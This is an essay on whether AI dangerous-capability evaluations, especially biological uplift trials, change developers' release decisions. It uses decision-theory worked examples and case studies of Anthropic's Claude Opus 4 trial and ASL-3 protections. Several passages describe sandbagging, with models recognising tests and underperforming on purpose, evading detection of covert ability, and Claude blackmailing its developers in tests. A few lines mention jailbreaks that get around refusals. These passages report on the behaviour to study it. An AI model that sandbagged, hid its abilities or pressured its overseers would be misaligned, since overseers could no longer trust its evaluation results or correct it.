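Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight developers in June 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described sets. Two years later, models clearly outscored the experts on most of these sets and scored close to full marks on two of the three public sets that companies used most often. The exception was SecureBio's virology test, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent in their own specialities.

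Companies kept reporting the saturated tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic included LAB-Bench again in its Claude 4 report and, according to Stein-Perlman, did not repeat the warning.

Saturation does not always support the sceptics' case, because a company that can no longer rule out danger may respond by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Ho and Berg consider that decision largely justified, even though they think the available tests gave no strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon. They regard a low score on these tests as a good sign but a high score as ambiguous.

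Other developers published no results to dispute. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological evaluations. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers, and Amazon said it had done some red-teaming on its Nova models, but Stein-Perlman found no results from either company.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually publish evaluation results, although its draft framework had promised to share them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in that draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. By then xAI had begun to publish some figures, reporting that its models answered none of a set of harmful requests by default and 1 per cent when the tester used a trick to get around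 their refusals.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 but did not publish the report that Reed and colleagues graded until 27 June. Some test results were public by 9 June, when Stein-Perlman criticised them, and Ho and Berg cited a card for the preview version four days later. Google may have had the results when it decided to release the model, but customers were using it before outsiders could examine the full case for release.

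### Frameworks that leave the decision open

If a framework says only that a company "may consider" a pause, no test result can conflict with it. SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than discretionary ones. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its oversight, and the four areas count equally.

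Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16, and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54, so a large part of the shortfall comes from companies omitting commitments that others have already made.

The scores on individual criteria matter more for release decisions than the overall scores do. Ten of the twelve companies earned at least half marks for describing how they decide whether a model may proceed. Yet all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The typical framework therefore explains how the company will decide, but not how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to refuse to proceed. Checks on that judgement are also scarce. Seven companies scored zero on internal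 audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish findings without interference.

SaferAI set its standard deliberately high, and its researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They also disclose that they had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. They graded documents, not conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly, and a company that broke detailed promises could score well. The choice of what to grade affects the ranking. Meta scored 21 per cent here but 5 per cent on AI Lab Watch's broader scorecard. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders cannot predict a company's decision from its rules, but much weaker evidence that test results have no influence inside the company.

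### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Even a company with precise rules could not use tests to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that breaks into a computer system during a test can do at least that much, but if it fails, someone with better tools may still succeed with the same model later.

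Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Stein-Perlman also cites a rise from 5 to 100 per cent on Meta's tests, but adds that the model turned out to have no dangerous cyber abilities. Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests were not good evidence for it.

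How a company counts attempts can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts allowed. On part of another set of research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in earlier tests by METR, though Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. A commenter called sanxiyn claimed to be disclosing previously unknown software flaws that Sonnet 4 had found, and said that anyone who could not get the model to do this was at fault.

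A failed test is less reassuring the more often a dangerous model would fail it. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has the dangerous ability, and *m* the probability that a model with the ability would fail the test. Assume that a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model is dangerous is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 20 per cent and testers miss the ability half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to about 11 per cent. If they miss it one time in twenty, it falls to about 1 per cent. The same score can be strong or weak evidence, and readers cannot tell which unless the report shows how hard the testers tried.

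*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a low score can support a claim of safety. The testers must have considered every relevant route to harm. Success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one, because otherwise an attacker could take a path that the test does not cover. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make companies state these assumptions and defend them before independent experts, and to halt development if a company cannot.

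For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle meet these conditions. The testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusals. They would lose that advantage if the weights were published or stolen. A low score from well-equipped testers can therefore be good evidence that a poorly funded amateur would not find dangerous uses either, so Barnett and Thiergart's general statement that failures are not strong evidence is too broad. The statement is better supported for governments, which may have more skill and money than the testers, and for models that act on their own.

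A model acting on its own might use abilities that testers had not found. It might also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model on the task, but that requires examples of success, and none exist for an attack nobody has thought of yet.

### What still holds in late 2026

Stein-Perlman's description of what companies claim went out of date within months. His August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Instead of arguing that the models were incapable of serious harm, as they had before, the companies argued that classifiers and security would prevent it. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that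 their protections against misuse were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing on the subject, and he found xAI's claims dubious.

That change is evidence against the prediction that results would not affect safeguards much. OpenAI had written in the o3 report that it expected to cross its threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards, so the test results were plausibly influencing its plans even though it said the threshold had not been met. A sceptic can reply that executives may have expected the next model to be better with or without a test. That explanation fits OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 less well. If OpenAI had ignored its results, it would have had little reason to tighten its controls during testing or to classify the model as Critical afterwards.

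The complaint that evaluations lack human comparisons has also weakened, at least for tests run by outsiders. In a 2026 pre-release assessment of a model, SecureBio compared the model's scores with those of human specialists, though it noted that many specialists had answered only part of each test. The comparison that Google DeepMind left out in 2025 is therefore practical to make before a launch.

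Companies have made less progress on saying what result would change their minds. Anthropic's current policy still largely leaves open which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has passed a threshold. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, lists what readers would need in order to check five main kinds of safety claim, and what publications typically leave out. Its proposed checks would cover claims that an evaluation was sufficient to justify a release. The paper appeared in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the system cards published in the following months, which may have closed those gaps.

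Doubts about low scores matter more now because companies rely more on those scores outside biology. In the 2025 thread, a commenter called perepelart complained that Anthropic had published only a few lines about tests in which Claude blackmailed its developers. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic's case for safety did not depend on its tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic later published a fuller account, and by August 2026 its Risk Report did rely on evidence from behavioural tests, including for its claim that the models probably lack a strong ability to do harmful things without being noticed.

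In a 2026 analysis published by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, the author considers such assessments less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. Models probably recognise the tests of covert ability, testers have plausibly failed to draw out everything the models can do, and a model might underperform deliberately. According to the analysis, METR broadly shares the companies' view that the assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty. More tests of the same kind would not easily settle this disagreement, because a model that knows it is being watched could fail them whether or not it has the ability.

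## The objection to experiments run only because they can be run

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to say which results would change their minds. Suppose researchers planning an experiment list every result it could produce and, next to each one, what they, the company and anyone else who hears of it would then do. If all the entries are the same, no result can justify the experiment. A laboratory, volunteers and money may make the experiment possible, but they are not a reason to run it.

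The objection is hard to prove, because one would have to show that nobody, now or later, would act differently depending on the result, and a single exception is enough to answer it. It also doesn't apply to people who want knowledge for its own sake. But developers and funders defend dangerous-capability evaluations as a way to prevent harm, and a result can't prevent harm unless somebody acts on it.

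### Who has raised it

In early 2025 the campaigner Holly Elmore wrote that she could see no safety benefit in a new AI benchmark. She said people had once believed that evaluation results would shock lawmakers into action, but too few people understand frontier AI for results to have that effect without recommendations, policies and enforcement attached. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took up her complaint in *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?* and came closest to stating the general objection. He argued that policymakers do not find such results convincing, "so there's no if-then action plan here".

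*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, applies a similar argument to outside testers. Apollo Research, which tests models before release, had published an account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk. In it, Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. The adviser replied that no such regulation existed, and knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. This does not rule out a company choosing to change its plans after seeing its own results, as OpenAI did with Astra.

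These critics all allow that results could matter. Elmore and the adviser think results change little while no law requires a response, and they would rather spend the effort on getting such a law. Their objection is therefore weaker than the general one, and a government could remove it by passing one.

Some people who favour evaluations accept this objection's premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties the practical value of these tests to whether their findings inform deployment decisions, and lists as one way they can fail that other priorities may override an accurate result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out a procedure for designing evaluations around decisions. The designer first identifies the decision the evaluation will inform, then the threats that matter to it, then the abilities a model would need to carry out those threats, and finally the level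 at which each ability becomes dangerous. A team that starts with a test it knows how to run, and then looks for a use, reverses this order. In the paper's running example, someone has to decide whether to allow the deployment of a system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure.

### A different complaint: measuring what is cheap

Critics also say that developers measure what is easy to measure. Ho and Berg note that existing biological evaluations arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that make some experts doubt the threat of AI-enabled weapons. Staff at SecureBio often hear the same criticism of their own question sets. This complaint is about the quality of a test's evidence, which is a separate issue from whether the test was run only because it could be.

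A crude test can change a decision. Until recently, according to METR, companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology question sets as part of their case for ruling out danger. Those sets were a poor measure of laboratory skill, but a high score would have removed part of that case. But if a company has already done everything it is willing to do, even an excellent test may not change its decision.

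The remedies differ too. Someone who thinks the tests measure the wrong thing will ask for more realistic ones. Realistic trials are slower and cost more, so their results are more likely to arrive after the decision, and switching to them can strengthen the first objection.

### What a test is worth

Decision theorists have a formula for this. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed it in 1961, and Ronald Howard gave a well-known treatment in 1966. The value of a test is the expected value of the best action after the result, minus the expected value of the best action now:

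V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here *e* is a possible result, P(e) is its probability, *a* is an action, and EU is expected utility, an action's probability-weighted average payoff. In the first term the decision-maker picks the best action for each result, while in the second it has to pick one action without knowing the result.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance its new model is dangerous. It can release the model without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

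| Action | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected now (20% danger) | After a positive result (67%) | After a negative result (5.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain release | +10 | −90 | −10 | −56.7 | +4.74 |
| Release with safeguards | +6 | −14 | +2 | −7.33 | +4.95 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability of danger, plain release is worth 10 − 100*p*, release with safeguards is worth 6 − 20*p*, and holding is worth zero. The two kinds of release are equal when *p* is 5 per cent, and release with safeguards equals holding when *p* is 30 per cent. Release with safeguards is therefore the best choice between 5 and 30 per cent. Without a test, the company chooses it and expects to gain 2.

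Now suppose the company runs a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of safe ones. The test comes back positive 24 per cent of the time, with 16 points from dangerous models it catches and 8 from safe ones it wrongly flags. After a positive result the chance of danger is 16/24, or 67 per cent, and the company should hold the release. After a negative result it is 4/76, or 5.3 per cent, which is just above the 5 per cent line, so the company should keep the safeguards. With the test the company expects 0.76 × 4.95, or 3.76, which makes the test worth 1.76.

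All of that value comes from the positive result, after which the company avoids an expected loss of 7.33 by holding the model. If the company would never hold a model, it adds safeguards after either result, and the test is worth 0 even though it is just as accurate.

A better test could still be worth something to a company that never holds. If the test caught just over 81 per cent of dangerous models, a negative result would bring the chance of danger below 5 per cent and the company could drop the safeguards. A test that caught 85 per cent would be worth 0.6 to the company. Such a company can gain from this test only by learning that it can drop the safeguards.

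### Good's theorem and its conditions

A natural reply is that more information can't hurt. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this, showing that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had sketched the result in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

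Without the test, the company has to choose one action whatever the truth is, while the test lets it choose a different action for each result. It can also ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so the extra options cannot lower the value of its best plan. In the example, ignoring the test gives 2 and using it gives 3.76.

The philosopher Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain from a test is zero when every result leads to the same choice, or when the agent is already certain what the result will be. The objection is about the first case. Good's proof shows that such a test does no harm if it is free, but the theorem does not answer the objection because it gives no reason to pay for the test.

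The proof also depends on conditions that AI testing often breaks. Skyrms lists several, including that the experiment costs nothing and that running it does not change the thing under test or anything else that matters. He illustrates the second with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. Testers of a dangerous model can make a similar mistake when, to find out what it can do, they build a version without refusals, which someone could steal, or give it tools and a target. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal cyber evaluation, so the evaluation caused some of the danger it was meant to measure.

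The agent must also have the same choices after the experiment as before. If a company waits two months for a trial, a competitor may launch a similar model in the meantime, and withholding its own model will then prevent less harm. And the agent must be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and take the best action. An executive who expects to explain away any bad result does not meet this condition.

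*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case where the knowledge itself changes the payoffs. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is, but she would rather not, because knowing would spoil the novel. A company can be in a similar position if courts and the public would punish it more for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous than for releasing one it never tested. Avoiding the test may then serve the company's interests, but it would not serve those of the people at risk, which is an argument for not leaving the choice to the company.

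The theorem doesn't require evidence that establishes anything with certainty. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers experiments which only make a claim more or less probable, as a red-teamer's judgement does. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which counts an act as good or bad news about the world even where the act causes nothing. But the known failures involve someone who has predicted the agent's choice, and release decisions rarely involve such a predictor.

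### Results that outlast the tested model

A defender of uplift trials can argue that their value comes after the first decision. One of the researchers behind Active Site's 153-person laboratory trial makes this case in an essay for METR. The trial found that AI access had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks, but it gave a baseline for what novices can do in a laboratory, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI raises the success rate by, say, 15 percentage points, the baseline will help people interpret that increase.

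A baseline is useful only if someone runs the later trial and acts on its results. Otherwise, defending an experiment as a baseline just moves the objection to a second experiment, which may have no use either. But collecting a baseline is reasonable if the trials continue, and there is a case for doing it early. The comparison group has to work without AI, and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists the spread of AI features into ordinary tools among the things that can spoil such a trial. Researchers may find it harder each year to recruit people who have only an AI-free internet to work with.

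The result for the AI group goes out of date much faster. Companies launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and a finding that older models gave little help does not show that newer ones would also give little help. A finding of danger would stay relevant longer. A commenter on the SecureBio article reasoned that if one model gives real uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

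To get more out of each trial, SecureBio proposes that researchers record in detail how participants used the model and where it misled them, then look for question-set items that reveal the same weakness. A newer model that answers those items correctly would probably also have avoided the mistake in the laboratory. SecureBio calls such items "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood markers that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. Another commenter warned that using a chat log to estimate how much a model changed the chance of success requires many assumptions.

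In the worked example, suppose a trial changes nothing about the model it tested but helps the company improve its routine test to catch 85 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80. The value of the routine test then rises from 1.76 to 2.5 per release. That adds 0.74 for each later model in the same position, or 7.4 over ten releases, which is more than four times the value of the original test for one release. This reply succeeds if the trial's records do improve the cheaper tests, which SecureBio has so far only proposed.

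According to the METR essay, a second benefit of the trial is that it changed people's minds. The result surprised most of the biologists and forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. The trial therefore did more than confirm what everyone already knew, but this doesn't show that anyone acted differently. In the example, a company that lowers its estimate from 20 per cent to 10 still adds safeguards, and so does one that raises it to 29. The revision matters if it crosses the 5 or 30 per cent threshold, or if it affects some other choice, such as whether to pay for stronger classifiers next year. The essay calls the revised estimates helpful for decision-making but does not name a decision.

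People may also fail to revise their estimates in the same direction. *The limits of black box evaluations* argues that people interpret results through theories they rarely state, and that those who disagree about the theory will disagree about what a result means. For example, a null result in a trial of novices can reassure someone who fears amateurs, but someone who fears trained biologists with one missing skill learns much less from it, because the trial did not recruit any.

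The METR essay also gives companies advice that partly answers the objection and partly strengthens it. It recommends deciding in advance which results would trigger safeguards, which supplies the missing if-then plan. It also recommends building the safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because developing good classifiers probably takes months. But a company that does this may well switch its safeguards on as soon as they work, and a later trial can then matter only if the company is prepared to strengthen them, relax them or withdraw the model.

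### Readers outside the company

When Elmore dismissed the new benchmark, the programmer Jim Babcock replied that experts use evaluations to follow what AI can do, not only for advocacy. Even if a developer ignores a result, others might act on it. A government could tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, or a health agency could buy protective equipment.

The example can include such a reader. Suppose the company never holds back a release, so the test is worth nothing to it. A health agency can spend 1 unit on preparations that will save 4 if the model turns out to be dangerous. At a 20 per cent chance of danger, the expected saving is 0.8, less than the cost, so the agency does not prepare. After a positive result, the expected saving rises to 2.67, so it does. The test is therefore worth 0.4 to the agency, and the objection fails even though the company's behaviour never changes.

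This is the best of the replies, but it works only if the result reaches the agency, and confidentiality agreements can prevent that. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes METR's chief executive as saying that the group did its earlier work under such agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone to a concern.

Planners also need the result in a form they can use. A health minister cannot tell from a virology test score how much more likely an attack has become. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from an AI governance research centre, argues that capability results have to be converted into risk assessments before they can inform high-stakes policy. It recommends combining a qualitative assessment that draws on national security expertise with a quantitative one that shows how uncertain the estimate is and which premises experts dispute.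 Without this work, the agency in the example has no estimate to move from 20 to 67 per cent.

Stein-Perlman doubted that governments respond to evaluations at all, and Mowshowitz had given up hope of convincing policymakers. One commenter on *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* agreed that evaluations had lost much of their value for governance, but thought they could still support a company's own safety argument by establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Those judgements date from 2025. Commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* pointed out that several jurisdictions have since passed AI laws, and one believed that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in passing them.

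Another commenter there described regulation as a chicken-and-egg problem, because lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Someone therefore has to develop the method while testing is still voluntary. This is a good reason to develop and try out a method, but a weaker reason to repeat the test on every new model once the method works. The ControlAI adviser thinks the effort is counterproductive because it draws people and money away from campaigning for the law. That could be true, but the post doesn't estimate how many evaluators would otherwise have become campaigners, or how much they would have achieved.

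The adviser also objects that evaluators let a company go ahead until someone shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove safety first. Where the burden of proof lies affects what a test is for. If the company in the example thought the chance of danger was 40 per cent, its best action without a test would be to hold. The same test would then be worth about 2.1, all of it from the negative result, which would permit a release with safeguards. Putting the burden of proof on developers would therefore give them a strong reason to run evaluations, but an equally strong reason to choose easy ones.

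### What testing costs

A test has to be worth more than it costs, and costs vary widely. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. SecureBio says a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and a fraction of that to run on each new model. METR estimates that SecureBio's virology test cost $0.4 million, which is within that range, but that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. METR adds that models now beat most question sets within months, which makes their cost per year of useful life closer to that of a trial. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

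These sums are small for a frontier developer, and if money were the only constraint, a test could be worth running even with a very small chance of changing a decision. But skilled staff are scarcer, and METR names talent, especially people who can run the operation, as the main barrier to more trials. The main harm of a pointless trial is therefore that it keeps the team from running a useful one. METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, which will be harder to carry out than a study of novices.

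Delay is a bigger problem for a single release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and a rigorous trial can take many weeks. In the example, if the loss from waiting for the result exceeds 1.76, the company should decide without it. The METR essay proposes separating the two schedules, with quick tests for each release and a large trial perhaps twice a year to check that the quick tests are still informative. If the trial's results are bad, a company can then tighten its safeguards. The essay acknowledges that this works only where the release is reversible, which rules out models with published weights.

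Some tests create dangerous knowledge, because the closer an evaluation comes to a real attack, the more it resembles instructions for one. SecureBio notes that the most valid tests may have to stay entirely private, which prevents outsiders from checking them. It suggests sharing them with independent auditors as a partial solution. Publishing only the scores also has drawbacks. According to *What's the deal with evals*, every new chart encourages laboratories to raise the score. That is plausible for tests of hacking and automated research, since customers pay for those skills, but less so for tests of pathogen design. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that laboratories use somewhat frightening results to promote themselves, and that the public slowly gets used to such results. If he is right, each alarming result that leads to nothing makes people less likely to act on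 the next one.

A false all-clear can do more damage than any of these. The company with a 20 per cent chance of danger might believe that its test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models when it actually catches 40, perhaps because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. A negative result lowers the company's estimate of the danger to about 1.4 per cent, so it releases the model without safeguards, but the true chance is about 14 per cent. On average the company loses 3.6, when it would have gained 2 by adding safeguards and never testing. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities, because the company expected the test to be well worth running.

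Large trials can also mislead. SecureBio warns that if a trial has the wrong participants, too few of them or too short a duration, readers may conclude that there is no risk when the design could not have detected it. In biology, a mistaken all-clear also does far more harm than a false alarm. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped them, and real users may learn to do better within months. METR therefore advises researchers to describe their methods openly and to record predictions before the results come in, and cautions policymakers against relying on a trial alone.

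## Biological uplift trials and what developers did with the results

Researchers and AI developers have published roughly a dozen trials that compare how well people do biological tasks with and without an AI model. Most used written tasks, such as answering questions or planning an attack, because these are cheaper and safer than sending novices into a laboratory. Several appeared long after the model they tested had gone on sale, too late to affect its release. But Anthropic ran its trial of Claude Opus 4 before the launch and published both the scores and the cut-offs it was using.

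### Two planning studies from January 2024

In January 2024 the research institute RAND and OpenAI published studies of similar design about a week apart. RAND had 36 people, including experts, students and novices, plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. People with one model scored slightly worse than those without a model, and people with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the public versions of the models and sometimes ran into refusals, so the study measured how much the models helped when their safeguards were on.

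OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people. Half had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course, according to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post about the study. OpenAI randomly gave people either the internet alone or the internet and a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. Participants then completed tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and their answers were scored out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

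These gains were not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes them as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The forum post's title called this "no effect", a stronger claim than the data support. All four averages were higher with GPT-4, and each comparison had only about 25 people per group. A study with groups of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, so this one could easily have missed a smaller gain.

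OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten months earlier, in March 2023, so the result could not have affected the decision to release it. The company presented the study as part of its work on better evaluation methods for the Preparedness Framework, which was then a month old.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial and its cut-offs

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. In the models' system card, Anthropic reports a trial that tested whether they help people write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days for the task. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

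Anthropic said that a model would create significant additional risk if it multiplied the control group's score by 5 or more, and that the risk would remain acceptable if it multiplied the score by 2.8 or less.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (previous round, regraded) | not stated | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
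| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 cut-off and so in the acceptable range, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for stronger protections. This caution was justified, because the groups were too small to establish which side of 2.8 the true ratio was on. Anthropic does not define the ± figures, but if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

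Ho and Berg noticed that the upper cut-off was probably impossible to reach, because five times the control group's score is more than 100 per cent. Anthropic gave an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the AI group would have needed 105 per cent. The trial could therefore clear a model or fail to clear it, but could not show that it had crossed the threshold. This is odd, because elsewhere in the system card Anthropic describes human uplift trials as the usual way to establish that a model has done so.

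Every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans was workable. Anthropic concedes that written trials are much less demanding than the real task, which also takes practical skill, materials and persistence, but it kept a similar cut-off to be conservative.

Anthropic also had results from two automated tests of long virology tasks. It took a score below 50 per cent as ruling the danger out, a score above 80 per cent as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Deloitte's red-teamers thought the model substantially increased the risk at certain points on the way to a weapon. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable.

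The decision to release Sonnet 4 under ordinary protections was less clear-cut than its trial score suggests. The model scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the automated tasks, too high to rule out the danger, so Anthropic's scheme required further evaluation. The uplift trial could have served that purpose, but its participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision. Red-teamers found no significant increase in harm from Sonnet 4, which supports the decision, but the evidence was weaker than for a clear pass.

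### How Anthropic arrived at ASL-3

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels. All of the company's earlier models had launched under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, and for any model that Anthropic could not show was far enough below that threshold.

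Opus 4 was the first model to launch under ASL-3. Its misuse classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic used slower monitoring to look for attacks that had got past them. It offered outside researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. It also exempted vetted users from some of the blocking.

To prevent theft of the weights, the company used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

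Anthropic's documents give slightly different accounts of why it activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without finding that the model had reached the threshold. According to the system card, the failure to rule out ASL-3 "led to our precautionary decision". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice but had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. After launching it, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed protection. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in running them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes a proactive decision made in the lead-up to the release.

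If Anthropic had already decided on ASL-3, the Opus 4 trial did not cause the decision. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet results are a more likely cause, because they led the company to expect that a model would soon approach or cross the threshold. In that case, the evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the safeguards on Opus 4.

The later trial could still have affected which safety level applied to Opus 4. Anthropic said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further work showed that it was below the threshold, and a much lower score would have strengthened the case for doing so. A much higher score might have raised the question of whether the model needed ASL-4, a possibility Anthropic had to rule out before launching it under ASL-3.

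The early decision also complicates the comparison between the two models released in May. Anthropic had promised the extra protections only for its most advanced model, so that promise, as well as Sonnet 4's lower scores, could explain why Sonnet 4 launched without them. Even so, the policy required evidence that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold, which Anthropic could not have provided without tests.

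In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch the first real test of Anthropic's 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. Anthropic met the pledge to the extent that the safeguards were running on launch day. The test would have been harder if the safeguards had not been ready, because Anthropic would then have had to hold back a finished model.

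Few other developers had a similar result to act on. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study, perhaps because the model was old. Meta mentioned a trial with novices for Llama 4 but gave no results.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the practical work, whereas Anthropic's participants only had to write a plan. Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and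 the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no technical instructions. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered before the work began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of a sequence that models how someone would build a virus. Four of the participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent) did so.

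Active Site gives the success rates for the individual tasks:

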